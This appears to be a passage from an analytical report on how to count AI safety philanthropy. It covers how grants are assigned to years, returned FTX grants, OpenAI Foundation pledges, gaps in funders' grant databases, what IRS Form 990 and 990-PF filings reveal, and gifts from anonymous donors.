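The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $9.7 million of matching pledges in 2025 also look conditional. Coefficient described its $10 million grant for a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman as "initial", which suggests that it might give more. That isn't a pledge, so only the $10 million belongs in a total.

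A donor and recipient often book the same grant in different years, even though they apply the same test. A board may approve a grant in December and tell the recipient in January. Their financial years may end in different months. They may read the agreement differently, for instance on whether a clause about "satisfactory progress" is a real hurdle. Some foundations record grants as they pay out the cash, so a three-year grant appears in three years of their accounts and one year of the recipient's. The funder's public database may use yet another date, as the Epoch grant suggests.

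Reported contributions can therefore mislead even when a group, unlike MIRI, is still receiving money. If the group records a three-year unconditional pledge in the first year, it may report almost no contributions in the next two, even though the instalments arrive on schedule.

### Grants that never arrived, or went back

All three booking rules rely on the funder eventually paying, but the FTX Future Fund never paid many of the grants it had committed to.

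McAleese put the fund's AI safety grants at about $20 million by June 2022 and $32 million by August. These totals are closest to the amount approved. His count stops at 1 August, shortly before the period in which many donations had to be returned, which covered those received after 11 August.

The cut-off is sensible, but it leaves out any later grants that recipients were able to keep. Among the grants it includes, a two-year grant from spring 2022 is hard to count because the first instalment may have arrived but the second almost certainly didn't. Counting the whole grant in 2022 overstates the funding, and spreading it over two years includes money in 2023 that no longer existed. Counting the actual payments is accurate, but those amounts may be hard to find.

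Returned money needs its own entry. A compiler can subtract a returned FTX grant from 2022, when the fund gave it, or from the year the recipient sent it back. Subtracting it from 2022 is better for a historical series, because otherwise a later year shows a drop in giving that donors that year didn't cause. Either way, the compiler should keep the research in the record. If a group spent an FTX grant in 2022 and later repaid it from another donor's gift, the research still happened, and the other donor ended up paying for it.

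### The $665 million that arrived in one day's prices

The 2021 cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) raises the opposite difficulty, because FLI received the money long before most of it reached anyone else. Counting the gift when it was approved or when it was paid puts all $665 million in 2021. The gift can't be spread over the years of its term, because it was open-ended.

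One of McAleese's readers guessed that the gift would add at least $50 million a year and raise the field's total by about half, if it was worth over $500 million and FLI spent a tenth of it each year. FLI's grants in 2025 came to $7.08 million, roughly a seventh of that $50 million. The gap would be smaller in a total that included FLI's spending on its own advocacy, but the guess was much too high as a forecast of grants.

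The $665 million is also only the gift's value when FLI received it. Cryptocurrency prices can change a lot before a charity sells, so the value in the 2021 accounts may differ from the amount FLI could eventually distribute. Counting FLI's grants and its own spending as they happen avoids both guesses.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has promised, approved and paid

The same caution applies on a far larger scale to the OpenAI Foundation, whose assets are not gifts to AI safety until it gives them to someone. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with a stake worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of that stake is shares in OpenAI and rights to more of them.

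The foundation's largest promise is $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", its term for reducing the risks of AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the foundation hadn't given a timetable. In March 2026 the foundation made a more definite pledge of $1 billion in grants over the next year, Fortune (2026) reported.

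By early December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report. The figures need separate lines:

| Stage | Amount, all causes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Promised, no timetable | $25 billion | by December 2025 |
| Pledged for the next year | at least $1 billion | March 2026 |
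| Approved in about eight months | $1 billion | December 2026 |
| Paid | several hundred million dollars | December 2026 |
| Awarded in 2025 | about $41 million | full year |

These lines overlap, so they can't be added together. The approved grants are presumably how the foundation is meeting the March pledge, and they may also count towards the $25 billion. The foundation has kept the pledge ahead of schedule if "grant out" means approving grants, but it was still some way short of it if recipients must have the money.

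The payments are catching up, though, so a 2026 total that used September's figure of nearly $200 million would already be out of date.

In July 2025 OpenAI promised $50 million for nonprofits. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* shows $40.5 million awarded to 208 community organisations that December and the remaining $9.5 million in 2026. All $50 million belongs to 2025 if grants are counted when they are promised, but $9.5 million of it moves to 2026 if they are counted when they are awarded. The foundation then committed another $50 million to the same programme and announced the 163 recipients on 1 October in *Supporting Communities* (2026).

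None of that $100 million is AI safety funding, even under a broad definition. It goes to things like local services, arts groups and community journalism. Almost all of the about $41 million that the foundation awarded in 2025 came from this programme, which is why Manifund's figure for the foundation's AI safety giving that year is zero.

For 2026, the best available starting point is the $130 million or more in AI resilience grants that the foundation was finalising in June, about an eighth of the $1 billion it has since approved for all causes. The programme also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so a compiler could enter only the AI safety part as a 2026 commitment. The reported payments cover all causes together, so a compiler can't tell from them how much has been paid to AI safety.

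## How complete are grant databases and payout reports?

A compiler has to find a grant in a public record before netting it or assigning it to a year. Funders' own lists are the best evidence of who gave what, but each funder sets its own rules for what to publish and when. Someone who doesn't know those rules can easily mistake a publishing delay for a fall in giving.

### What Coefficient Giving leaves out

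Gaps in Coefficient Giving's records matter most because it is much larger than the other funders. Each of its funds has a database containing "the vast majority of grants that the fund has made", according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. Staff typically add an entry within a few months of making a grant, though they sometimes wait for the grantee to announce it first. They group some similar grants into one entry. In rare cases they leave a grant out because publicity could put the grantee at risk or make the work much less effective.

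If a grant is published late, the total for the latest year is too low until the entry appears, and a grant that is never published stays missing. Grouping several grants into one entry doesn't change the total, but it affects counts and averages. For example, one Open Philanthropy summary covers two grants, worth $580,236 together, to Good Ancestors, which works on Australian policy. Databases may also include contracts, such as payments for publicly available research, so not every entry is strictly a grant.

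Until mid-2025, the funder also wrote a short summary of most grants, often including how long the grant would last. Without these summaries, it is harder to divide the money from new grants among the years they cover.

Money from other donors is a larger omission. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, warned in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (March 2025) that the database offered "an increasingly inaccurate picture of our overall work". It generally left out gifts that other donors made on the organisation's advice, partly because staff didn't want to take undue credit. Donors other than Good Ventures accounted for about 15% of the funds the organisation raised or directed in 2024, across all causes. The database was otherwise almost the same as Good Ventures' own, and Berger was considering dropping it.

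Coefficient now keeps a separate list for each fund, and its published rules don't mention other donors' gifts. If it still leaves them out, the omission has probably grown. In 2025, those donors gave roughly a fifth of the money Coefficient directed (over $200 million of at least $1 billion).

A list of grants can also miss investments. Coefficient and Good Ventures put money into some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. Manifund reports that in October 2026 they said they donate their shares in such companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that their AI policy funding stays independent of any financial interest. Someone who totals only AI grants would miss the investment, and might later find the shares listed as a malaria donation.

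### Checking the lists against the funder's own totals

Coefficient has published its own totals for AI safety, so we can compare them with what compilers found in its databases.

| Year | Compiler's count | Coefficient's own figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $63.6M (McAleese, January 2025) | $168M |
| 2025 | $409.3M (two funds' lists, October 2026) | $351M |
| 2026 | $286.9M (the same two lists, October 2026) | $352M in August alone |

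Missing grants could explain why the count for 2024 is well under half the funder's figure, but not why the count for 2025 is 17% above it.

Much of the difference for 2024 is probably due to scope. Coefficient's figure includes fieldbuilding, which means courses, training and other ways of bringing people into the field, and the funder often files these grants under a heading other than AI. In a November 2025 copy of Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, 13 of the 20 newest entries carry the label "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and add up to $29.2 million. Another three, worth $26.8 million, went to AI safety courses, bootcamps and career advice but carry the label "Global Catastrophic Risks". BlueDot Impact received $25.6 million of that. Filtering by the AI label would miss almost half of the AI safety money in those 20 entries.

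McAleese also did his count in January 2025, when Coefficient probably hadn't yet published many of its grants from late 2024. Gifts from other donors are a less likely explanation. If they made up 15% of the $168 million, they would account for $25 million, about a quarter of the $104 million gap.

We can't tell from the totals how much of the gap comes from each cause. Coefficient's narrow figure for 2024, $46 million for technical safety, is lower than McAleese's, so he may have found nearly all the funding that fit his definition. Repeating his count today with the same filter would show how much of the gap came from grants being recorded late.

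Manifund's 2025 count is larger than Coefficient's figure of $351 million because Manifund included all of the fund for broader catastrophic risks. The AI fund's list alone totals about $27 million less than Coefficient's figure. BlueDot's grant would account for almost all of that difference if it is in the broader fund's list.

Comparing Coefficient Giving's $351 million figure with the grant lists assumes that the figure includes policy grants. In the post where it published the figure, Coefficient Giving mentions a new head of AI policy work in Washington, but doesn't say whether the total includes policy grants. Good Ventures' AI-labelled entries for June 2025 include $8.3 million for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and $2.8 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI. If the funder's figure leaves out grants like these, anyone comparing the two has to remove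 them from the lists first.

The two lists add up to $58 million more than Coefficient's figure of $351 million. If more than $58 million of the listed grants are for policy, biosecurity or anything else outside Coefficient's category, some of the $351 million must be missing from both lists. That seems quite likely, but nobody has published the grant-by-grant sorting needed to prove it.

Late entries are probably a small problem for 2025 by now. In July 2026 Manifund found 184 grants for 2025 in the AI fund's list, and by the autumn Coefficient's additions had brought the count to 189.

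The lists are clearly incomplete for 2026. Even if Coefficient had made every listed grant in August, at least $65 million of that month's commitments would be missing. Manifund names three missing grants, to Resolution, Redwood Research and Jacob Tsimerman's institute. Together they are worth over $240 million, about as much as all 75 grants in the AI fund's list for the year.

### How missing grants reversed a trend

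In November 2025, Jacco Rubens reported a decline in funding in *Historical EA funding data*, but later withdrew the claim. Unpublished grants had contributed to the apparent decline. Rubens had also thought that AI and other long-term causes were now displacing global health, but suspected that the apparent drop in GiveWell's grants was wrong or misleading.

A reader pointed to a discussion suggesting that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing "as much as half" of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks, the area that includes AI. That is plausible, since the copy of Good Ventures' nearly identical database from that month has no entries dated after June.

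Another reader thought the 2025 figures depended mostly on when each organisation published its grants, so compared only 2022 with 2024. On the original figures, funding for global health had fallen by 9%, long-term causes by 13%, animal welfare by 23% and support for the EA movement by 21%. Long-term causes had fallen by a larger percentage than global health, which didn't fit well with the idea that global health was being squeezed.

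Rubens then used fuller Open Philanthropy figures for 2024 and 2025, which allowed for grants not yet published and grants that never would be. We can't tell how much of the reversal came from this change rather than from adding other funders. Notably, though, the 2024 figure also needed correcting, more than ten months after the year ended. The figures for earlier years still came from the old database, with no allowance for unpublished grants.

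### Scaling up a part-year

Doubling half a year's records, as Rubens did for GiveWell, can go wrong because some of those records are still missing as well as because giving is uneven. The possible error is easy to work out:

**estimate ÷ true total = (share of the year's giving that falls in the months used × share of that money already published) ÷ fraction of the year used**

Suppose a funder gives $100 million in a year, $40 million of it in the first half. In the autumn, a compiler finds only $32 million of the first-half grants because the funder has not yet announced the other $8 million. Doubling $32 million to estimate the full year gives $64 million, which is over a third too low. The compiler would report a sharp fall even if the funder had also given $100 million the year before.

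One large grant can push the estimate the other way. BlueDot's $25.6 million is dated June 2025. A compiler who doubles the records through the end of June counts that grant as $51 million, while one who stops at the end of May leaves it out. Coefficient committed $351 million in the whole year, so moving the cut-off by one month could change an estimate by about 15% of that total. I'd rather publish the six-month total, labelled as such, than double it.

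### SFF lists recommendations

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a more detailed record, but it mainly lists what evaluators recommended, and the amounts paid can be higher or lower. For 2025, SFF recommended $34.33 million but expected to distribute $34.92 million. The extra $0.59 million comes from seven recipients whose early "speculation grants" were larger than their final recommendations. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, was recommended $289,000 but had already been awarded $433,911.

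Matching pledges can make actual payments lower than the recommended total. If no recipient qualified for its matching money, SFF's expected payments would fall to $25.2 million, about 73% of what it recommended. The true figure is probably between that and the full amount, since many of the recipients are established groups with other donors.

The matching pledges could also change each cause's share of the money paid. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) put AI's share at 86%, based on the amounts recommended. Nearly all the matching money was for AI work, and none of the main biosecurity groups had a matching pledge. If no recipient met its target, AI's share of the money paid would be about 80%.

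The gap between recommendations and awards was wider in 2024. The "Total Funding Recommended" column in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) adds up the recommendations from three groups of evaluators and a simulated average evaluator. These totalled $184,000 for the Atlas Computing Institute, but its speculation grant was $795,000. Across the round, recommendations totalled about $19.4 million and distributions about $21.1 million.

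McAleese counts $19.86 million in 2024 grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), including $13.2 million for AI safety, but SFF's homepage chart shows $41 million for that year. His count seems to cover only the main round. Part of the difference is a separate round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or safeguards built into AI chips, listed in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. If two thirds of the other $20 million or so also went to AI safety, his AI safety figure was about $13 million too low.

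SFF can also change a list after publishing it. The total it recommended for the main 2026 round fell from $64.58 million to $63.13 million in about two weeks. During that time, SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation for one researcher, who no longer appears in the list. But SFF had already paid that researcher a speculation grant, so anyone who copies the list today will miss that payment.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's reports and database

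Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) used to publish payout reports that explained their reasons for making grants. The reports took a lot of time to write and came out much later than the managers wanted. EA Funds therefore launched a public database that lists the project, recipient and amount for each public grant, and hoped to add entries soon after paying each grant.

The last narrative report from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) covers May 2023 to March 2024, so the narrative reports show no grants for 2025. In July 2026 Manifund wrote that the LTFF hadn't posted grant updates since the first quarter of 2024, but by November the fund's database had entries up to the second quarter of 2026. The database lists 20 grants worth $1,156,340 for 2025, which exactly matches the data behind EA Funds' own payout chart. The drop from the $5–6 million a year that the fund gave through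 2024 therefore looks real.

The database and the chart don't agree for other years:

| LTFF record, November 2026 | All years | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public database | 700 grants, $30.6M | 20 grants, $1.16M | 13 grants, $0.69M |
| Payout chart data | 823 grants, $35.5M | 20 grants, $1.16M | 18 grants, $1.52M |

The database is missing 123 grants worth $4.9 million, about 14% of the money. The missing grants average about $40,000, close to the $44,000 average for the listed grants, so a few unusually large grants don't explain the gap. Some are probably private, and others probably haven't been added yet. In the second half of October 2026, EA Funds added seven grants dated to the first quarter, which more than doubled the database's 2026 total.

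The fund's last grants may be harder to trace. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the managers had about $3.7 million left to distribute, twice what the database lists for 2025 and 2026 combined. Most of it was to go through Lightcone Commons, which had not published a list of recipients or a final total by 1 November. The rest went to the new Transformative AI Fund, which plans quarterly reports. It will leave private grants out of its database but include them in the reports' totals, so outsiders should be able to see how much money the database omits.

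### Smaller funders

Manifund has the most open record. Each project has a public page, and anyone can look up which regrantor gave how much and when. But its list of "Top grants in 2025" includes a $200,000 grant to the research group Forethought from February 2026 and two grants to Lyptus Research from April 2026. The heading may refer to the year of the regrantor's budget. A compiler who relied on it instead of the grant dates would put $350,000 in the wrong year.

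Other funders publish less:

| Funder | What it publishes | What is late or missing |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Running totals for two programmes and a list of "rapid grants" | The list has 851 of 1,181 rapid grants and $2.09M of $3.50M; there is no total for its "seed grants" |
| Future of Life Institute | A page of grants for the year | The page for 2025 appeared in July 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences | A directory of recipients | No award dates or total for a second group of 21 AI safety projects |
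| Longview Philanthropy | Overall totals | Only donors receive the reports on its private funds |
| OpenAI Foundation | Announcements and some lists of recipients | No list of its AI resilience grants by November 2026 |

Some of these gaps are deliberate. Longview Philanthropy keeps the reports private partly so that those funds can support confidential projects. BlueDot's gap matters less for a total than for a study of who receives small grants, because a compiler can use the running totals instead of the list.

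### Databases built from other databases

Several people have built sites that collect grant records so that compilers don't have to visit every funder's website, but these sites copy the gaps in funders' records and can add errors of their own. Soon after Brian Foerster launched the *EA Grants Database* in February 2026, a reader noticed that the smallest grants looked like cases where the script had misread the source. Another reader found no Coefficient grants after September, although one of Coefficient's own fund pages listed newer ones. In a monthly chart of the data, the largest funder would have appeared to stop giving. Foerster fixed both problems.

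Vipul Naik created the much older Donations List Website. Issa Rice's *Donations List Website tutorial and request for feedback* describes it as a record of donations by individuals, private foundations and others, if the donations are public or the donors have explicitly shared them. This makes it useful for finding personal gifts that no grantmaker lists. When Rice wrote the tutorial, Rice and Naik had been working on the site since January 2017 and were still adding data and features, with a launch planned for the end of 2019.

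Some of Naik's data is now in *Trace*, Manifund's much larger database. At his request, *Trace* carries a warning that the data is preliminary and nobody has fully vetted it. Someone who downloads only the table of grants could easily miss that warning.

Copies also go out of date. Trace's list of sources gives 25 August 2026 as the last update for EA Funds. A copy from that day can't include the seven LTFF grants that EA Funds added in October, even though those grants are dated early in the year.

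Trace's total for AI safety funding over all years rose from $2.8 billion at its launch in August 2026, as reported in *Announcing Trace*, to $3.5 billion by November. Some of the extra $700 million probably comes from better coverage rather than new giving. Comparing years within one newly downloaded copy of the whole database is therefore a better way to measure growth than comparing a new total with one saved in August.

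Agreement between two of these sites is weak evidence that either is complete, since both may have copied the same incomplete list. The largest grants, at least, are worth checking against the funder's announcements and the recipient's own page.

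## What can tax filings and audited accounts add?

US charities and private foundations must report their finances every year to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and anyone can read most of what they file. A funder chooses what goes into its own database, but a tax return follows fixed definitions and covers all the money the organisation received and paid. A compiler can use returns to check whether a funder paid a grant and how much the recipient spent. However, returns appear late and often describe a grant worth millions in two words.

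### What each form shows

Charities file Form 990, which gives the year's income, expenses and net assets. Grants to other US organisations go in Schedule I, which has a reporting threshold of $5,000, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024). Grants abroad go in Schedule F, as do grants to US organisations that are meant to be passed on to a designated foreign recipient, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule F (Form 990)*.

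Foreign grants can be much harder to identify. The tax return of Longview Philanthropy's US arm, which Siviq republishes, lists US grants by recipient, amount and purpose, such as $50,000 to Pacific Forum International for a dialogue between the US and China. It gives only a regional total of $892,714 for European grants, so a compiler can't tell how many groups shared the money or whether any of them works on AI.

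Private foundations file Form 990-PF, which names foreign recipients as well as American ones. The example used here is Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for July 2022 to June 2023. It gives four different figures for grants, all of them covering every cause:

| Good Ventures Foundation, year to June 2023 | Amount |
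|---|---|
| Grants recorded on the books | $369.4M |
| Grants paid in cash | $320.9M |
| Grants on the list "approved for future payment" | $134.7M |
| Grants still owed at the end of the year | $188.2M |

The IRS's *SOI Tax Stats* distinguishes the expenses recorded in a private foundation's books from its charitable disbursements. The first figure is close to what this report calls commitments, and the second is what it calls disbursements. A foundation can keep its books on a cash or accrual basis, but it must report charitable disbursements on a cash basis. The cash figure matters legally because a private foundation generally has to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, and the IRS counts only money that has left the foundation. It is probably the best public evidence of what a foundation paid.

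Adding the cash payments to the future payments gives $455.7 million, which overstates the year's commitments because some of the cash went on instalments of grants from earlier years. The book figure of $369.4 million is better. The list of future payments also seems to leave out instalments still due on older grants, which would explain why its total is $53.5 million below the amount owed. For instance, it omits the five-year grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) from 2021, although at least two yearly payments should still have been due.

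Websites that summarise these returns usually show total charitable disbursements, which include running costs. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists $337.7 million for this return, of which $16.7 million wasn't grants. Most of that $16.7 million is probably the $14.4 million the foundation paid a company for "grant administration".

For some grants, a foundation's tax return shows how much was committed, paid and spent, while a grant database would normally show only the commitment. If the recipient isn't a charity, the foundation has to monitor how it uses the money and attach a report to the return. Good Ventures Foundation awarded $5.5 million to Metaculus, a forecasting company, in May 2022. It paid half that month and half in January 2023, and its return shows that Metaculus had reported spending $1.6 million.

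### One grant in three records

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, was founded in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* records a grant to CAIS of $5,160,000 for general support in November 2022. The grant also appears in Open Philanthropy's tax return and, less visibly, in CAIS's.

| Record | What it shows | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Funder's database | $5,160,000 awarded | November 2022 |
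| Funder's Form 990-PF | $5,160,000 paid | July 2022 to June 2023 |
| CAIS's Form 990, income | $6,658,500 in contributions from all donors | April to December 2022 |
| CAIS's Form 990, expenses | $816,760 spent on everything | April to December 2022 |

The first two amounts match exactly, so the foundation paid the whole grant within its tax year. CAIS ended 2022 with $5.9 million in cash and no pledges left to collect, according to Intellispect's *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*, which republishes CAIS's tax return. It could hardly have had that much cash unless the grant had already arrived, so the payment almost certainly came in November or December.

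CAIS's contributions are higher than the grant because that line of the tax return covers every donor, and the public return doesn't name them. Most of the other $1.5 million probably came from the same source, because Open Philanthropy also recommended $1,433,000 for a CAIS philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes, and CAIS launched the fellowship in 2022. If CAIS recorded both grants that year, all other donors gave a total of $65,500.

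CAIS spent only 12% of what it received in 2022 because it was new and had five employees, and it carried the rest into 2023. For 2022, a top-down tally would include $5.16 million for this one grant, while a bottom-up sum would include $0.8 million for all of CAIS.

Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* lists another grant, of $4,025,729, for April 2023. This grant and the November 2022 one fall in different calendar years but in the same tax year for the foundation, so its return shows $9.2 million going to CAIS in one year. The return is on the 2022 form, but ProPublica lists it under 2023, the year the tax period ended. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile compiled from tax filings, dates both grants to 2023. Anyone who combined that profile with the funder's database could count the November grant twice, once under 2022 and once under 2023.

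Grantable's profile is still useful because it uses other organisations' tax returns to identify a charity's funders. It lists nine for CAIS, including OpenAI's nonprofit, which gave $333,333 in 2024, and a less obvious funder, Georgetown University, which gave $360,869 that year. Good Ventures Foundation had paid Georgetown $17.9 million in the year to June 2023 for its think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, so some of the money CAIS received from Georgetown may have originally come from the couple behind Good Ventures.

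### Checking payment schedules

The foundation's return also helps check some of the earlier guesses about when multi-year grants were paid. For CHAI, it shows a payment of $2,123,236, close to the $2.2 million a year estimated by spreading the grant evenly. An even spread works badly for the Alignment Research Center, a technical research group. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* describes $1.25 million "over two years" from November 2022, but the foundation paid all of it before the following July.

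An even split does fit Open Philanthropy's $5 million for the National Science Foundation. The tax return lists $2.5 million as paid and another $2.5 million as approved for later payment.

The return also breaks down two of Good Ventures' 2023 awards to EA Funds, which the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) shared with the EA Infrastructure Fund, into payments to a British and an American charity:

| Award | Paid to the British charity | Paid to the American charity | Still to pay in June 2023 |
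|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023, $3.15M | $1.50M | $1.65M | $0 |
| May 2023, $3.37M | $0.65M | $2.07M | $0.65M |

(The return doesn't give award dates for these payments, but the sums match exactly.)

A compiler counting payments should move $650,000 of the May award into a later tax year. The return lists each of these payments as being for both funds, so it doesn't show how much the LTFF received.

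### Up to two years late

A Form 990 or 990-PF is due four and a half months after the organisation's financial year ends, with an automatic six-month extension available. Large and complicated filers often use it. CAIS's return for 2022 reached the IRS on 15 November 2023, according to Cause IQ, and an officer of Good Ventures Foundation signed its return on 15 May 2024. Each date was the last day of that filer's extended period.

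A grant the foundation paid in July 2022 therefore appeared in its return almost two years later. The IRS and the websites that republish its data then take more time. Cause IQ didn't link the $5.16 million to CAIS until July 2024, twenty months after the award.

Tax returns become available too late to be much use for recent years. In January 2026, the newest Good Ventures return on ProPublica covered a period ending in June 2024. In August 2026, the newest METR return there was for calendar year 2024. For most of 2026, anyone writing about 2025 had to rely on databases, announcements and any accounts that organisations had chosen to publish early.

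A compiler also has to convert a July-to-June financial year before comparing it with a calendar year. The simplest way is to add half the total from each of the two returns that overlap the calendar year, but this assumes that the foundation pays grants at a steady rate.

Even within one set of returns, the trend can depend on the column:

| Good Ventures Foundation, year to June | Total expenses on the books | Charitable disbursements in cash |
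|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $226.7M | $168.4M |
| 2022 | $405.9M | $343.6M |
| 2023 | $423.4M | $337.7M |
| 2024 | $377.2M | $377.4M |

Between 2023 and 2024 the book column fell by 11% and the second column rose by 12%. The book column includes taxes and investment costs as well as grants, so it doesn't measure commitments alone, but someone who used it could report a cut in giving in a year when the foundation paid out more.

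### Two words for $26.7 million

Good Ventures Foundation's tax return for the year to June 2023 lists four payments to the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that works on defence, health, education and many other subjects. The payments total $26.7 million, more than half of the $46 million that McAleese found for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in calendar 2023. The return gives the purpose of each payment as "general support" and contains nothing that would help a compiler decide how much of the money to count as AI safety funding.

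The National Science Foundation payments have the same label. A reader would need the funder's database or the agency's announcement to know that they were for AI safety. Many of the individual scholarships are listed only as "educational scholarship", though others are listed with the name of a programme for AI researchers.

Similar names can also cause errors. Good Ventures Foundation paid $3 million to the "ARC Research Institute", a biomedical institute in Palo Alto unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, which is often called ARC. Software that matches grants by name could easily confuse the two.

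The purpose line in the foundation's return is sometimes more informative than the recipient's name. A $3 million payment to Redwood Research was for running a co-working space, not for Redwood's own research. The return also shows projects inside larger organisations. It lists $1.96 million for Epoch AI under Rethink Priorities, a research charity that also studies animal welfare and global health, and $463,693 for work on misalignment in language models under the Players Philanthropy Fund.

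The recipient's return usually omits that detail. METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center. In its 2024 return on ProPublica, its net assets and its surplus for the year are both $5,404,631, so it began the year with no net assets of its own. A compiler who wants METR's earlier spending has to look in the Alignment Research Center's return and work out which part belonged to the team. Even less is available for CHAI, because Berkeley is a public university and public universities generally don't have to file Form 990.

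### Giving that bypasses the foundation

A foundation's tax return covers one legal entity, but a donor may give through several. Good Ventures said it funded $575 million in grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2023. Adding half the spending from each of the foundation's two returns covering that year gives about $358 million, including running costs.

Some of the gap may be grants that Good Ventures approved in 2023 and paid later. But the $575 million includes $155 million for GiveWell-recommended charities and related grants. The return for the year to June 2023 lists no payment to the Against Malaria Foundation, one of GiveWell's best-known recommendations, which suggests that much of the money went through other bodies, such as a donor-advised fund.

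AI safety grants can take the same route. The $1,433,000 for CAIS's fellowship and prizes is in neither the foundation's payments for that year nor its list of future payments. Either the foundation paid it before July 2022 or another body paid it. A compiler who replaced the funder's database with the foundation's tax returns could miss grants like this, so it is safer to start from the database and check it against the returns.

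### Britain and Switzerland

In England and Wales, a charity has ten months after its financial year ends to file its accounts, about as long as a US charity gets with an extension. The regulator, the Charity Commission, publishes the accounts of all but the smallest charities online. Larger charities must also have their accounts audited, an outside check that a US tax return doesn't get.

British accounts can show projects inside a larger charity better than Form 990 can. They have to separate restricted funds, which donors gave for a particular purpose, and the notes usually show each fund's income, spending and remaining balance. These notes could help separate the projects at the Effective Ventures Foundation in Oxford, which hosted many connected with effective altruism. It received 16 payments worth $30.3 million from Good Ventures Foundation in the year to June 2023, for purposes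 ranging from career advice to office leases. About $11.4 million of that was for "general support", so even good notes might not show how much went to AI safety.

Some British nonprofits are not charities, however. Cambridge Effective Altruism, which received about $2 million from Good Ventures Foundation for general support, is a community interest company. Such companies file accounts at Companies House, the company register, where small companies have been able to omit income and spending from the public version. A compiler may then find what the organisation owns and owes, but not what it spent.

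Switzerland requires much less disclosure. Swiss foundations report to a supervisory authority, but neither foundations nor associations generally have to publish their accounts. Manifund credits the Swiss funder Macroscopic with $30 million in 2025, but there is no Swiss equivalent of Form 990-PF to check that figure against. An American group that received some of the money wouldn't have to name Macroscopic in its public return either, so a compiler has to rely on what Macroscopic and its grantees choose to disclose.

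### When to use which

Filings are the better source for how much a US foundation paid and how much a US charity spent in any year that ended at least two years ago. They are also the only regular source on reserves. For example, Good Ventures Foundation's assets grew from $5.9 billion in June 2023 to $7.9 billion a year later, which no grant database would show. Dustin Moskovitz gave the foundation $1.9 billion in the year to June 2023, and it still held most of that money at the end of the year. The gift therefore belongs in an estimate of what he and his wife could give, not in a total of what the field received.

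Filings also record grant money that recipients return. The foundation reported $2.2 million in returned grants that year, across all causes. A database may still list a grant at its original amount after the recipient has repaid part of it.

Databases are better than tax filings and audited accounts for finding out what a grant was for. Along with announcements, they are also the only practical source for what funders have done in the past year. Someone compiling a total for 2023 can check the largest grants in both databases and filings. The tax returns for 2026 would show how much of Coefficient Giving's billion dollars Good Ventures Foundation paid and how much went through other bodies, but most of them will not be public until 2028.

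## How much comes from donors who are not named?

About $75 million (13%) of the $573 million in Manifund's list for 2025 went through Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), neither of which publishes a list of the donors. A tally that includes those two rows still counts this money. Other gifts are missing entirely, because a private person gave directly to a charity and no funder or adviser reported it. Nobody has a total for those gifts, though there are ways to set rough limits on it.

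### Where the names drop out

US charities report their large donors to the IRS on Schedule B of Form 990. The public copy leaves out the donors' names and addresses unless the charity is a private foundation. It is supposed to include the amounts, except where an amount would identify the donor. Someone totalling donations who asks for the schedule may therefore learn that one person gave $2 million in shares, but not who it was.

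The largest known case in AI safety is the $15.6 million in cryptocurrency that one anonymous donor gave to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2021. It made up 60% of MIRI's contributions that year and was more than twice what MIRI spent. It equals about a fifth of McAleese's 2023 total for the three main funders he counted. No funder's database lists the gift, and we know about it only because MIRI announced it. If a charity says nothing about such a gift, the main trace is a contributions total higher than the sum of its known grants.

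A donor-advised fund leaves a bit more. The sponsoring charity's tax return lists the grant and the recipient, but gifts from thousands of unrelated donors appear under the same sponsor's name. The money can also sit in the account for years, because these funds have no annual payout requirement, as Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, and the first grants came to $500,000. (That was company money, and none of those grants was for AI safety.)

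Even well-known donors can move assets to a nonprofit that outsiders can't identify. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Good Ventures, were early investors in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites a spokesperson as saying that they moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025. If that nonprofit makes AI safety grants, a total based on Good Ventures' tax returns will omit them.

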